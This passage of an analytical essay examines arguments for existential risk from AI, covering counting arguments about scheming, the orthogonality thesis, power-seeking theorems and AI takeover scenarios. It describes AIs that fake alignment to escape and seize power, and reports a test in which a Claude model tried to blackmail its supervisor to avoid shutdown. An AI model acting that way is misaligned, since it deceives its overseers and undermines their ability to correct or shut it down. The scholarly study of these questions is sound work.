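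His support for line 4 has a similar gap. He argues that resources are limited, so maximising one utility function takes resources away from others, and concludes that most utility functions are hostile to human values. But two shopkeepers on the same street compete for customers without trying to destroy each other. The conclusion needs the further premise that an AI would pursue its goal to the maximum, and would gain more by taking what people have than by trading with them or leaving them alone.

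### Belrose and Pope's attack on counting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises a narrower argument with the same structure, from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. The argument is about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims while planning to escape and gain power. A schemer can do well in training with almost any long-term goal, because it has reason to behave until it is free, whereas an honest system does well only if its goals are fairly specific. So among the systems that do well, there are "more" schemers than honest ones, and other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

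Belrose and Pope reply with a parody, which argues that training should produce networks that merely memorise answers. Such a network can do well in training and still give any answer to new questions, while a network that has learned the real pattern cannot, so there are "more" memorisers. For example, a network might be trained to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, which makes 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair. Among the assignments that match the correct sums for 992 training pairs, the share that get even half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet real networks trained on this problem learn to add pairs that were not in their training data.

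Networks can represent many bad solutions, but ordinary training avoids them. When Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new examples, they got networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else. Many of these lay close to the networks that ordinary training finds. In the formula, the second bracket can therefore be small enough to outweigh the first.

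Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give every possibility the same probability if they have no reason to favour one. The principle gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. In the crudest case, someone divides them into a thing happening or not happening, so everything has a probability of 50%.

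A LessWrong post of May 2026, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, adds the example of Bertrand's paradox. It concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if the two end points are chosen at random, 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is chosen at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle. All three methods treat the possibilities equally, so equal treatment alone doesn't determine the answer.

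In line 7, Erhardt claims, without defending it, that training gives an AI a utility function. Belrose and Pope also reject this claim. They think an AI learns many habits that depend on context, and that people may later describe some of these as a goal. They call the opposing view "goal realism". If they are right, there is no list of possible goals for training to pick from, so there are no goals to count.

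### The replies

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he found a looser version of the argument more compelling. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope answer that people could have made the same argument about memorising, and that many machine-learning researchers did find it persuasive until the evidence went against it.

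Commenters on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* tried to repair the counting argument. One suggested counting complete specifications of an AI instead of goals. If every specification has the same length, a goal with a short description leaves more of it free to vary, so more specifications contain that goal and simple goals get more weight. This way of counting correctly predicts that networks learn to add, since the rule for addition is far shorter than a table of memorised answers. It can still predict misalignment, because simple goals need not be ones that people want.

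Another commenter asked what counting the possibilities added to the argument if simplicity determined their weights. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but anyone who has seen the flips can be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time. The number of wrong guesses doesn't matter, because the evidence makes nearly all of them improbable.

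The same commenter described an experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2023. They trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training rounds was enough to make the AI go for it, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted the new training data.

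Defenders of the count reply that if a system is clever enough to scheme, behaving well in training serves almost any goal it might have, so more training examples will not tell the goals apart. An AI that plays a simple video game cannot scheme, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about systems that can. This is also a fair objection to Belrose and Pope, who conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. They offer some reasons based on how networks learn. For instance, training tends to produce networks whose behaviour changes little when their input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. But to get from there to 0.1%, they also need the premise that the tendencies that make networks generalise well on ordinary tasks will give very capable systems acceptable motives, and the addition example does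 not establish this.

By 2026, the argument over counting had narrowed somewhat. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* grants that a count provides some evidence, but argues that people should give it less weight the further it is from how developers train these systems. The paper compares it to counting genomes. Of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, yet legs are common because evolution selected for them. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that selects against killing people as strongly as evolution selected for legs.

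A commenter who disagreed with the author gave some figures, warning that they were the first that came to mind. A superintelligent network chosen at random would have an astronomically small chance of being friendly. Training on human data might raise the chance to around 20%, and further training perhaps to 50%. The commenter meant this as a defence of counting, but almost all the final figure comes from beliefs about training.

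### Amounts hidden in yes-or-no wording

"Unreliable" is one of many words in this debate that sound yes-or-no but describe a matter of degree. Much of Grace's list for AI Impacts consists of such cases. The usual argument starts from the claim that advanced AI will be "goal-directed", and Grace replies that there are degrees of this. A thermostat is slightly goal-directed. A better one might also open and close the windows, and at the far extreme, a system might buy up research firms and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Businesses have reason to want more goal-directed systems, which need less supervision, but also to stop well short of the extreme, because a system that relentlessly pursues a badly specified aim causes trouble for its owner. The argument works only if the market will make systems goal-directed enough to be dangerous. It is unknown how goal-directed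 that is or how far the market will go, and the argument usually includes no estimate of either.

The word "misaligned" does not specify how far an AI's values are from the ones its developers want. People's values differ from one another's, and Grace infers that an AI's values could differ somewhat from any one person's without disaster. It is fairly easy to prove that there will be some gap between the values developers aim for and the values the system learns, but the argument requires that gap to be large enough to cause disaster. Grace suspects that it may be small, because AI systems had learned what human faces look like well enough that the faces they generated almost never lacked a nose. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values its developers want, since its real values could be anything.

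Grace's comparison with faces also depends on the unstated premise that training works about as well for things that are hard to check as for things that are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a pictured face has a nose. A commenter on Grace's page objected that people cannot observe values directly, and that an AI learning from human behaviour would also learn people's mistakes.

Grace finds another unstated amount in the claim that many goals give an AI reason to take over the world. Taking over the universe would, all else equal, help her with her goal of finding good romance. She doesn't attempt it because it would take an absurd amount of effort and there are easier ways to meet someone. A takeover would presumably take a superintelligence less effort. The claim depends on whether it would take so much less that a laughable plan became the best one available, and for what share of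 goals.

The same applies to how much thinking AI systems do in total. Grace says they probably couldn't take over if all of them together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. It also matters how much of that thinking they would use for their own goals instead of the work people had given them.

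Grace's most general test resembles Belrose and Pope's parody. She replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" in the argument for AI risk. Corporations pursue goals that do not match human welfare, and they can do things far beyond any individual, yet few people expect them to wipe out humanity. One could reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that they are not intelligent or coherent enough. Grace accepts that such differences may matter, but if they do, the argument should include them as premises. One can therefore find missing premises by looking for a parallel argument with a false conclusion and stating what makes the two cases different.

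Grace says that a gap in the argument may be fillable, and that she may not have read whoever filled it. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### If the case is cumulative

Bensinger could object that criticising his five premises misses the point, since he offered them only to organise a discussion. Biologists accept evolution because of fossils, anatomy, genetics and much other evidence, and the theory is no weaker for not fitting into five premises. If the case for AI ruin is similar, a checker should examine the evidence and how strongly each piece supports the conclusion.

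The checker would need a likelihood ratio for each item, and these ratios again depend on unstated premises. If gradient descent resembles natural selection in the relevant way, the fact that natural selection left humans with proxy goals is some evidence that alignment will fail. If it doesn't, humans would have had the same proxy goals whether or not alignment was going to fail, so the ratio is 1 and the observation isn't evidence either way. Because Erhardt's analogy leaves this premise out, it gives the checker no reason to choose one ratio over another.

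The checker would also have to find out whether the items are independent. Suppose someone starts at 5% and hears five considerations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the five are independent, their ratios multiply to 32 and raise the credence to about 63%. If all five depend on one doubtful assumption, they may count for little more than one, which would raise it only to about 10%. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger says that many of his supporting arguments bear on more than one premise, and he cites a single essay, Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, for four of his five premises. An essay can contain many independent points, so this doesn't prove that he counted anything twice, but a checker would have to go through the points to find out.

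Some of the evidence is also hard for an outsider to examine. Bensinger quotes his colleague Nate Soares, who thinks alignment is difficult mainly because of his own experience working on it. That experience may be excellent evidence for Soares, but anyone else has to decide how far to trust his impression. Bensinger also says it can be hard to identify accurately which considerations most influenced a given person.

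*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, complains that their argument is hard to respond to because they do not clearly lay out their premises or present a theory that data could refute. A cumulative case can rightly survive the loss of one piece of evidence, but a critic who refutes that piece needs to know how much this should weaken the case. Believers could list their main pieces of evidence with a rough weight for each, and say what they would have expected to see if they were wrong. Sceptics who rely on a general impression that the danger is overblown could do the same.

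### What podcast guests leave out

The best available count of unstated premises in this debate comes from Koçak and colleagues, who reported a figure of 76% for guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. In the September 2026 version of their study, the figure covers 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, from episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. They also sorted the premises into five types: factual (how things are or were), forecast (how things will be), causal (what leads to what), evaluative (what is good or bad), and definitional (what a word covers).

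They then paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs in which both came from the same person. Of the remaining 9,182 pairs, 82% contradicted each other. Within those pairs they looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. The last column of the table gives the share each type would have if people disagreed about every type in proportion to how often it came up. The two definitional figures for existential risk are what remains after subtracting the other types from 100%.

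| Type of premise | Share left unstated, all topics | Share of root disagreements, existential risk | Share expected from frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 32.3% | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 4.9% | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 9.1% | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 42.5% | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | 39.7% | about 4% | about 5.5% |

Speakers most often leave out their values and definitions, but on existential risk they seldom disagree about these and mostly disagree about causes and forecasts. They nearly always state their forecasts but leave about a third of their causal premises unsaid. Someone looking for the unstated source of a disagreement about existential risk should therefore probably start with the causal premises, such as the link between the number of possible goals and the outcome of training. These figures don't prove that the unstated causal premises are the ones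 people disagree about, because the researchers counted omissions and disagreements separately.

Sceptics leave premises out too. The investor Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that the case for existential risk has none. The models that Koçak and colleagues used to extract the arguments filled in the unstated premise that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim. Most people would probably agree that it sounds like one, but someone who thinks disaster is the normal result of building a more capable species will not, and Andreessen's principle gives them no reason to change their mind.

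The figures depend a good deal on the language models. DeepSeek and Claude worked separately on each task, and GPT-4.1 compared their results and made the final decision. The models extracted the arguments from summaries they had written themselves, not directly from the transcripts, so they could have counted a premise as unstated when the guest had said it but the summary had omitted it. Two doctoral students checked a sample against these summaries and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation. This suggests that the chains match the summaries, but it is weaker evidence that the guests would recognise the premises as their own. All the guests also came from one podcast, and people may leave more unsaid in conversation than in print.

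A deeper difficulty is that more than one premise can usually fill a gap. For Yampolskiy, the models supplied the premise that no one has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely, which they classed as factual. They could instead have supplied the much stronger causal claim that complexity makes bugs unavoidable. A long enough record of bug-free software would refute either premise, but only the causal one gives a reason why future engineers could not do better than past ones. Yampolskiy could say which premise he relies on, but the method does not include asking the speakers.

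## Two premises put into exact form

Philosophers and mathematicians have tried to state exactly two premises that many versions of the argument share. One is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. People use it to argue against the hope that a superintelligence would be too wise to do anything terrible. The other is instrumental convergence, which is supposed to explain why an AI with a strange goal would interfere with people.

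### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises and a conclusion. Slightly reworded, they are:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

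Müller and Cannon call the first premise the singularity claim and the second the orthogonality thesis, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. On Bostrom's view, a brilliant mind could want only to count grains of sand or make paperclips. Müller and Cannon take his "more or less" to exclude paradoxical cases, such as a very intelligent agent whose goal requires it to become stupid.

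Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true if each is read charitably, but they object that these readings give "intelligence" two different meanings. In the singularity claim, the word means general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have and a superintelligence would have more of. In the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses it to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or finding good ways to reach whatever goal one already has.

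The argument is invalid if "intelligence" changes meaning halfway through, as Erhardt's would be if "unreliable" did. Müller and Cannon make the change visible by attaching a small *g* (general) or *i* (instrumental) to "intelligence". Their first premise is then that an AI with superhuman general intelligence would be out of control. Their second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any goals. Together, these premises imply nothing about the goals of the AI in the first premise. General intelligence may well include instrumental intelligence, but the orthogonality thesis would still cover only the instrumental part.

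### One sense for both premises

The obvious repair is to use the same sense twice, and Müller and Cannon try it both ways.

If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people with general intelligence can reflect on their goals. Someone raised to count grains of sand could start to wonder whether it was worth doing, and stop. A defender of the thesis would have to claim that a superintelligence could not or would not reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or would not act on the revised ones. Müller and Cannon think any of these claims would need substantial new arguments, because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

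If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim becomes doubtful. The Go program AlphaGo is already far better than any human at its goal of winning the game, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about the world beyond the board. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a more worrying machine, whose makers tell it to maximise its chess performance. It realises that it would do better with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and no risk of being turned off. It might even conclude that killing all humans was the safest way to achieve its goal.

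Müller and Cannon point out that this machine has gone from thinking about chess moves to thinking about its wider situation. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why an AI that can think as broadly as a general would never consider whether its goal is a good one.

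Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++". In the usual story, it can work out that it cannot win at Go if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it apparently cannot work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary. They conclude that no notion of intelligence is both broad enough to make AI an existential risk and narrow enough to exclude ethical reflection. They add that they could be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating in any case.

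### Considering a goal and caring about it

One of the two posted the paper to LessWrong to find out what they had missed. In the discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk), a commenter pointed out that the orthogonality thesis doesn't limit what an agent can consider, since an agent can consider any proposition without being moved by it. Another commenter, who believes in objective moral truths, granted that the machine could have most of the thoughts on the forbidden list, and that it could know making paperclips was morally wrong and still make them.

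Müller and Cannon had considered this possibility. They noted that philosophers disagree about whether someone can really know what is right and have no motivation to do it. Kant thought that more rational beings would also be better motivated, and Hume denied it. So Müller and Cannon regarded moral insight without moral motivation as an extra assumption that would need a defense.

The mathematician Häggström (2021) offers a defence in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, starting with another ambiguity. Calling a thought "accessible" to an AI could mean that the AI can ask whether it is true, or that the AI can come to believe it. A superintelligence can ask anything that people can ask. But more intelligence can make a false claim harder to believe, and being unable to believe that the Moon is made of green cheese, for example, does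 not make a mind less intelligent.

One of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. Häggström argues that "negative utility" means fewer wins to a machine that cares only about Go, so the thought is false and a superintelligence would not believe it. The phrase could also mean something independent of the machine's goal, such as more suffering or more violations of the Ten Commandments. The machine could then see that the thought was true but would have no reason to care.

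Häggström also explains why an AI might reflect on its final goal and keep it. Suppose that a machine built to maximise paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. It would switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and promised to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it did, because switching would then lead to more paperclips. Since all of this reasoning serves the goal that the machine already has, Häggström concludes that the argument for existential risk requires only instrumental intelligence.

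Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, Häggström's paperclip machine is less predictable than he thinks. It might drop its goal, but that is reassuring only if the next goal is likely to be better.

Several commenters on LessWrong similarly argued that humans reflect on their goals and still want very different things. Andrew Wiles wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and a Buddhist may want to reach nirvana. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist could both become much more intelligent without either changing sides. For reflection to make AI safe, it would have to lead most agents in the same direction, and that direction would have to be good for humans. Müller and Cannon's side answered that they were perhaps assuming that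 the results of reflection are not random. A commenter replied that this was not enough, because AIs might reliably conclude that humans are evil beings who had enslaved them.

Reflection might also come too late. One commenter imagined a machine that destroys all life, fills galaxies with computers and proves every possible theorem about Go. It stops to think only thirty million years later, and realises that Go didn't matter.

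Another commenter offered a mathematical counterexample, AIXI-tl, a precisely defined AI that would need far too much computation for anyone to run. It is superintelligent in theory, and reasoning never makes it change its goal. Someone objected, fairly it seems, that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it is little evidence about agents that can. AIXI-tl is evidence that great skill doesn't require reflection on goals, but not that an agent that reflects on its goals will keep them.

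### Is there a single sense?

One sense of "intelligence" does seem to work in both premises, and Müller and Cannon quote it themselves. After comparing more than 70 definitions, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. AlphaGo has little of this ability, because it can act in only one environment. A system with far more of it than any human would have to understand electricity, money and persuasion. It would also have to understand ethics well enough to predict what people will do, since people are part of its environment. Such a system could plausibly be out of human control, but the definition doesn't specify the system's goals.

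If both premises use this sense, the argument no longer depends on an ambiguity. The orthogonality thesis becomes the claim that an agent could be this capable, understand ethics well, reflect on its final goal and still have almost any goal. Müller and Cannon's question about reflection is therefore still a good one, but it raises doubt about that premise, not about the argument's logic.

For the premise to fail, Häggström says, there would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to compel it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three parts. Häggström doubts the combination but cannot rule it out, and he admits that his argument about paperclips is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. The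 researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests an intermediate possibility, that reflection might lead AIs to one of a limited number of stable goals. Their makers would then have to steer them towards a good one.

Even the Tall Order would not guarantee that humans survive. Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality requires maximising pleasure. A superintelligence that followed that morality would have a reason to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

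The discussion on LessWrong also made the argument's conclusion more exact. A commenter read "would be out of human control" as "would definitely be", and said that most people who worry about AI believe only that it could be. Müller and Cannon's side agreed that they had meant "definitely" and that the argument perhaps didn't need it. They later posted a more careful version. Its first premise is that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, then there is an existential risk. Its second premise is that there is such a prospect, and its conclusion is that there is an existential risk.

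The word "can" needs similar care, because the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, while people often want to know which are likely. For example, a surgeon could hate their patients, but that possibility alone is not a reason to cancel an operation. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the modest claim about possibility and then rely on a stronger one.

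So defining intelligence as Legg and Hutter do, and using that definition throughout, answers the charge of invalidity. The reader still has to judge whether understanding ethics would change what a superintelligence wants, which is mostly a philosophical question, and how likely dangerous goals are, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't address.

### Bostrom's claim about power

*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, an online map of the debate, points out that Müller and Cannon's two premises leave out instrumental convergence, so they are not quite Bostrom's own argument. His argument needs that idea or something like it, because a goal such as counting grains of sand has no obvious connection with harming people.

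Omohundro's chess computer is an informal example of instrumental convergence. In 2012, Bostrom argued more generally that certain things, such as self-preservation and resources, would help an agent across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The argument for existential risk depends on the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". Very few people want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is not only because they expect to fail but also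 because most would not enjoy it.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) is the best-known attempt to prove a result in this area. Turner and colleagues describe two opposing views. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture. Others suspect that such fears come from imagining machines as people. Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether a machine would still tend to seek power if one assumed nothing human about it.

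They used a standard model of decisions called a Markov decision process. It has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action that takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. Every state has a reward, a number for how well it meets the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. An optimal policy collects the most reward possible, where later rewards may count for less.

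### One outcome against three

A small example shows the main idea. An agent comes to a fork. If it goes left, it ends up in outcome A and stays there forever. If it goes right, it can choose outcome B, C or D, and it then stays there forever. The agent cares only about which outcome it ends up in. In outcome A, someone might have switched the agent off.

Nobody knows what the agent wants, so suppose that the values of the four outcomes are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, for example numbers between 0 and 1. Ties then have a probability of zero, and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value. Going left is best only if A beats the other three, which happens one time in four. Going right is best three times in four. If there are *n* outcomes on the right and one on the left, then:

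P(going right is best) = n / (n + 1)

With 99 outcomes on the right, the probability is 99%. The agent, which doesn't fear death or enjoy power, goes right because its favourite outcome is probably there.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average, over a range of possible goals. Their formula is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

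Here *s* is the state, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent cares about the future. V* is the total reward the agent would collect from that state if it chose perfectly, and R(s) is the reward for being in the starting state. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ gets close to 1. If the values are random numbers between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2, which is the average of one such number. The state just after the agent turns right has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three such numbers.

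The theorems don't need independent draws. Turner and colleagues start with any set of values and consider all the ways of shuffling them among the states. The values 9, 5, 4 and 1 can go to A, B, C and D in 24 ways. A gets the 9 in six of these, so going right is best in the other 18. Going right is always best in at least half the shuffles, because swapping the values of A and B turns each shuffle in which A is best into its own different shuffle in which going right is best. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for a large class of environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises "at least half" to "at least three-quarters" for one small environment from the earlier paper, in which the agent can end up shut down or stay in one of three other places.

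The result most relevant to AI concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. For most shuffles, such an agent will not end up in any one particular state for good, as long as it has others to choose from. Models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most shuffles give it a reason to avoid being shut down. The same holds for Pac-Man with its usual rules but arbitrary rewards in place of the score. Dying at once leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities open. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that dying immediately would be best for Pac-Man under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

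The theorem applies to more than shutdown. In the small example, C is also best only one time in four. Turner and colleagues say that, for the same reason, most robots would not idle for ever in the exact centre of a room. Shutdown differs in that a robot cannot leave it, whereas it can pass through the centre of a room.

An agent is also sometimes better off choosing less power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one road leads to three final outcomes and a quicker road leads to only two of them. The first road gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is worth taking only if the agent's favourite outcome is the one the quicker road doesn't reach. If the agent's values are random, that happens one time in three.

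### What the theorem assumes

Turner and colleagues caution that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Their results depend on several assumptions:

- The agent chooses perfectly. Real systems learn by trial and error and rarely find the best policy.
- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. In most real tasks, it would have only partial information.
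- Every shuffle of the rewards counts equally, so no outcome is more likely than another to be the one that the agent values most.
- Nobody has trained the agent. The model starts with an agent that already has a goal, and does not describe how it got one.

The result depends heavily on counting every shuffle equally. Suppose that the developers want an agent that will accept being switched off, and they partly succeed. The values of B, C and D are still random numbers between 0 and 1, but the value of A is now a random number between 0.5 and 1.5. The probability that going left is best rises from 25% to about 73%, even though the fork is the same and still has three outcomes on the right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

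Turner's later work addressed the assumption of perfect choice. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he still regarded optimal policies as a reasonable way to represent highly intelligent agents, but only as a first step. The next chapter extends the theory to policies that systems learn. However, Turner and Tadepalli's figure of three-quarters is still a share of all possible shuffles, so, like the counting arguments, it does not measure how often training would produce each goal.

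### What the critics found

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses ordinary decision theory instead of Markov decision processes. He imagines an AI called Sia whose desires are random, and asks which choices those desires are likely to favour. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping her current desires, and having more choices later. The last two resemble items on Bostrom's list. But according to Thorstad, Gallow concludes that without assuming more about what an AI wants, nobody can show that it would seek power in a dangerous way.

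The biases can also conflict. An AI that seized power might have more choices afterwards, but the attempt would be a gamble, and it might lose the choices that depend on having people to deal with. When someone asked about a particular case on LessWrong, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. He also asked critics of his way of choosing Sia's desires at random which probability distribution he should have used. That is a fair question for anyone who says that "most" goals lead to power-seeking. If they don't mean most random goals, they need to describe and defend the distribution they do mean.

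Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is somewhat more favourable to Bostrom. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but concludes that the claim may not help much with predictions, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, learning Mandarin and getting a pilot's licence both let a person do new things, but neither gives more power than the other for every purpose. The claim is more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since someone who could do almost anything would have less need to choose between Mandarin and flying. If Tarsney is right, instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the kind of AI that people fear most, but only if such an AI would have a real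 chance of taking over.

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems. One is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, since even an AI with the goal of saving the whales would have a reason to stay switched on. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad finds little argument for this step, and Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others.

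In another objection, Thorstad supposes that the developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the AI can only count sheep and from which it can never return. By the logic of the theorem, most goals would now favour going there. In the small example, if going left led to 97 kinds of sheep-counting and going right led to three other outcomes, going left would be best 97% of the time. Thorstad doesn't expect this to work on a superintelligence, and nobody should, because a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. But then the number of states on each side matters less than how the agent sees the differences between them. Defenders can answer that the outcomes open to a running AI really do differ in ways that matter for many goals. That is plausible, but it is a further claim about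 the world and about goals that doesn't follow from the theorem.

Thorstad's third objection is to the shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would be a robber, and if we add blackmail and murder to the list, most possible shuffles favour a crime. That doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because he got his values from his upbringing, not from a shuffle. He thinks that a superintelligence with even an imperfect capacity for moral learning would conclude that being shut down was better than disempowering humanity.

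As evidence that AI can learn such things, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But as the commenters on the orthogonality thesis pointed out, a model can give the right answer without being motivated by it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who have written about how humanity might survive AI, cite tests in which leading models behaved worse than Thorstad's example would suggest. In one, a version of Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. These situations were artificial, and we can't infer what a superintelligence would want from them or from GPT-4o's refusal.

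Cappelen and colleagues accept that it is still uncertain how strong instrumental convergence is. They suggest strengthening the argument by assuming more about the AI's circumstances. If people constantly destroyed AIs, replaced them with better models and took what they produced, the AIs would have more reason to seek power over people. One would then have to estimate how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. Their own argument only requires these considerations to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points.

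The word "useful" also needs a definition. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. One candidate is that an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving it. On that account, buying a single lottery ticket promotes the goal of retiring early, because it slightly raises the probability of doing so, even though few people would rely on a ticket to retire.

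The theorems show that a preference for keeping options open can follow from the structure of a choice and an even spread of goals, without any human feelings, so not every worry about power-seeking comes from confusing machines with people. But they don't establish what spread of goals training would produce. A developer who expects to make A the favourite outcome nine times out of ten can accept the proof and still expect the agent to go left. The theorems also leave open whether an AI would need to disempower people to keep its options open, and how far it would go.

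## A forecast whose assumptions were in its code

Much of the argument's urgency comes from the belief that very capable AI will arrive soon, which the theorems about power don't cover. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and soon become superintelligent. Scott Alexander, the blogger who recommends epistemic learned helplessness, wrote the prose. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks.

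The project also published a simulation to explain why it thought 2027 was plausible, and made the code public. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used it to predict when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman coder is well short of a superintelligence, but the project expects such coders to speed up AI research enough to lead to one. That is a separate premise with its own supporting document.

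### Extending a trend

The simulation starts from a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the system completes at a stated success rate. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds, on average, at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, though the AI itself may take more or less time. METR found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so the success rate has to be stated.

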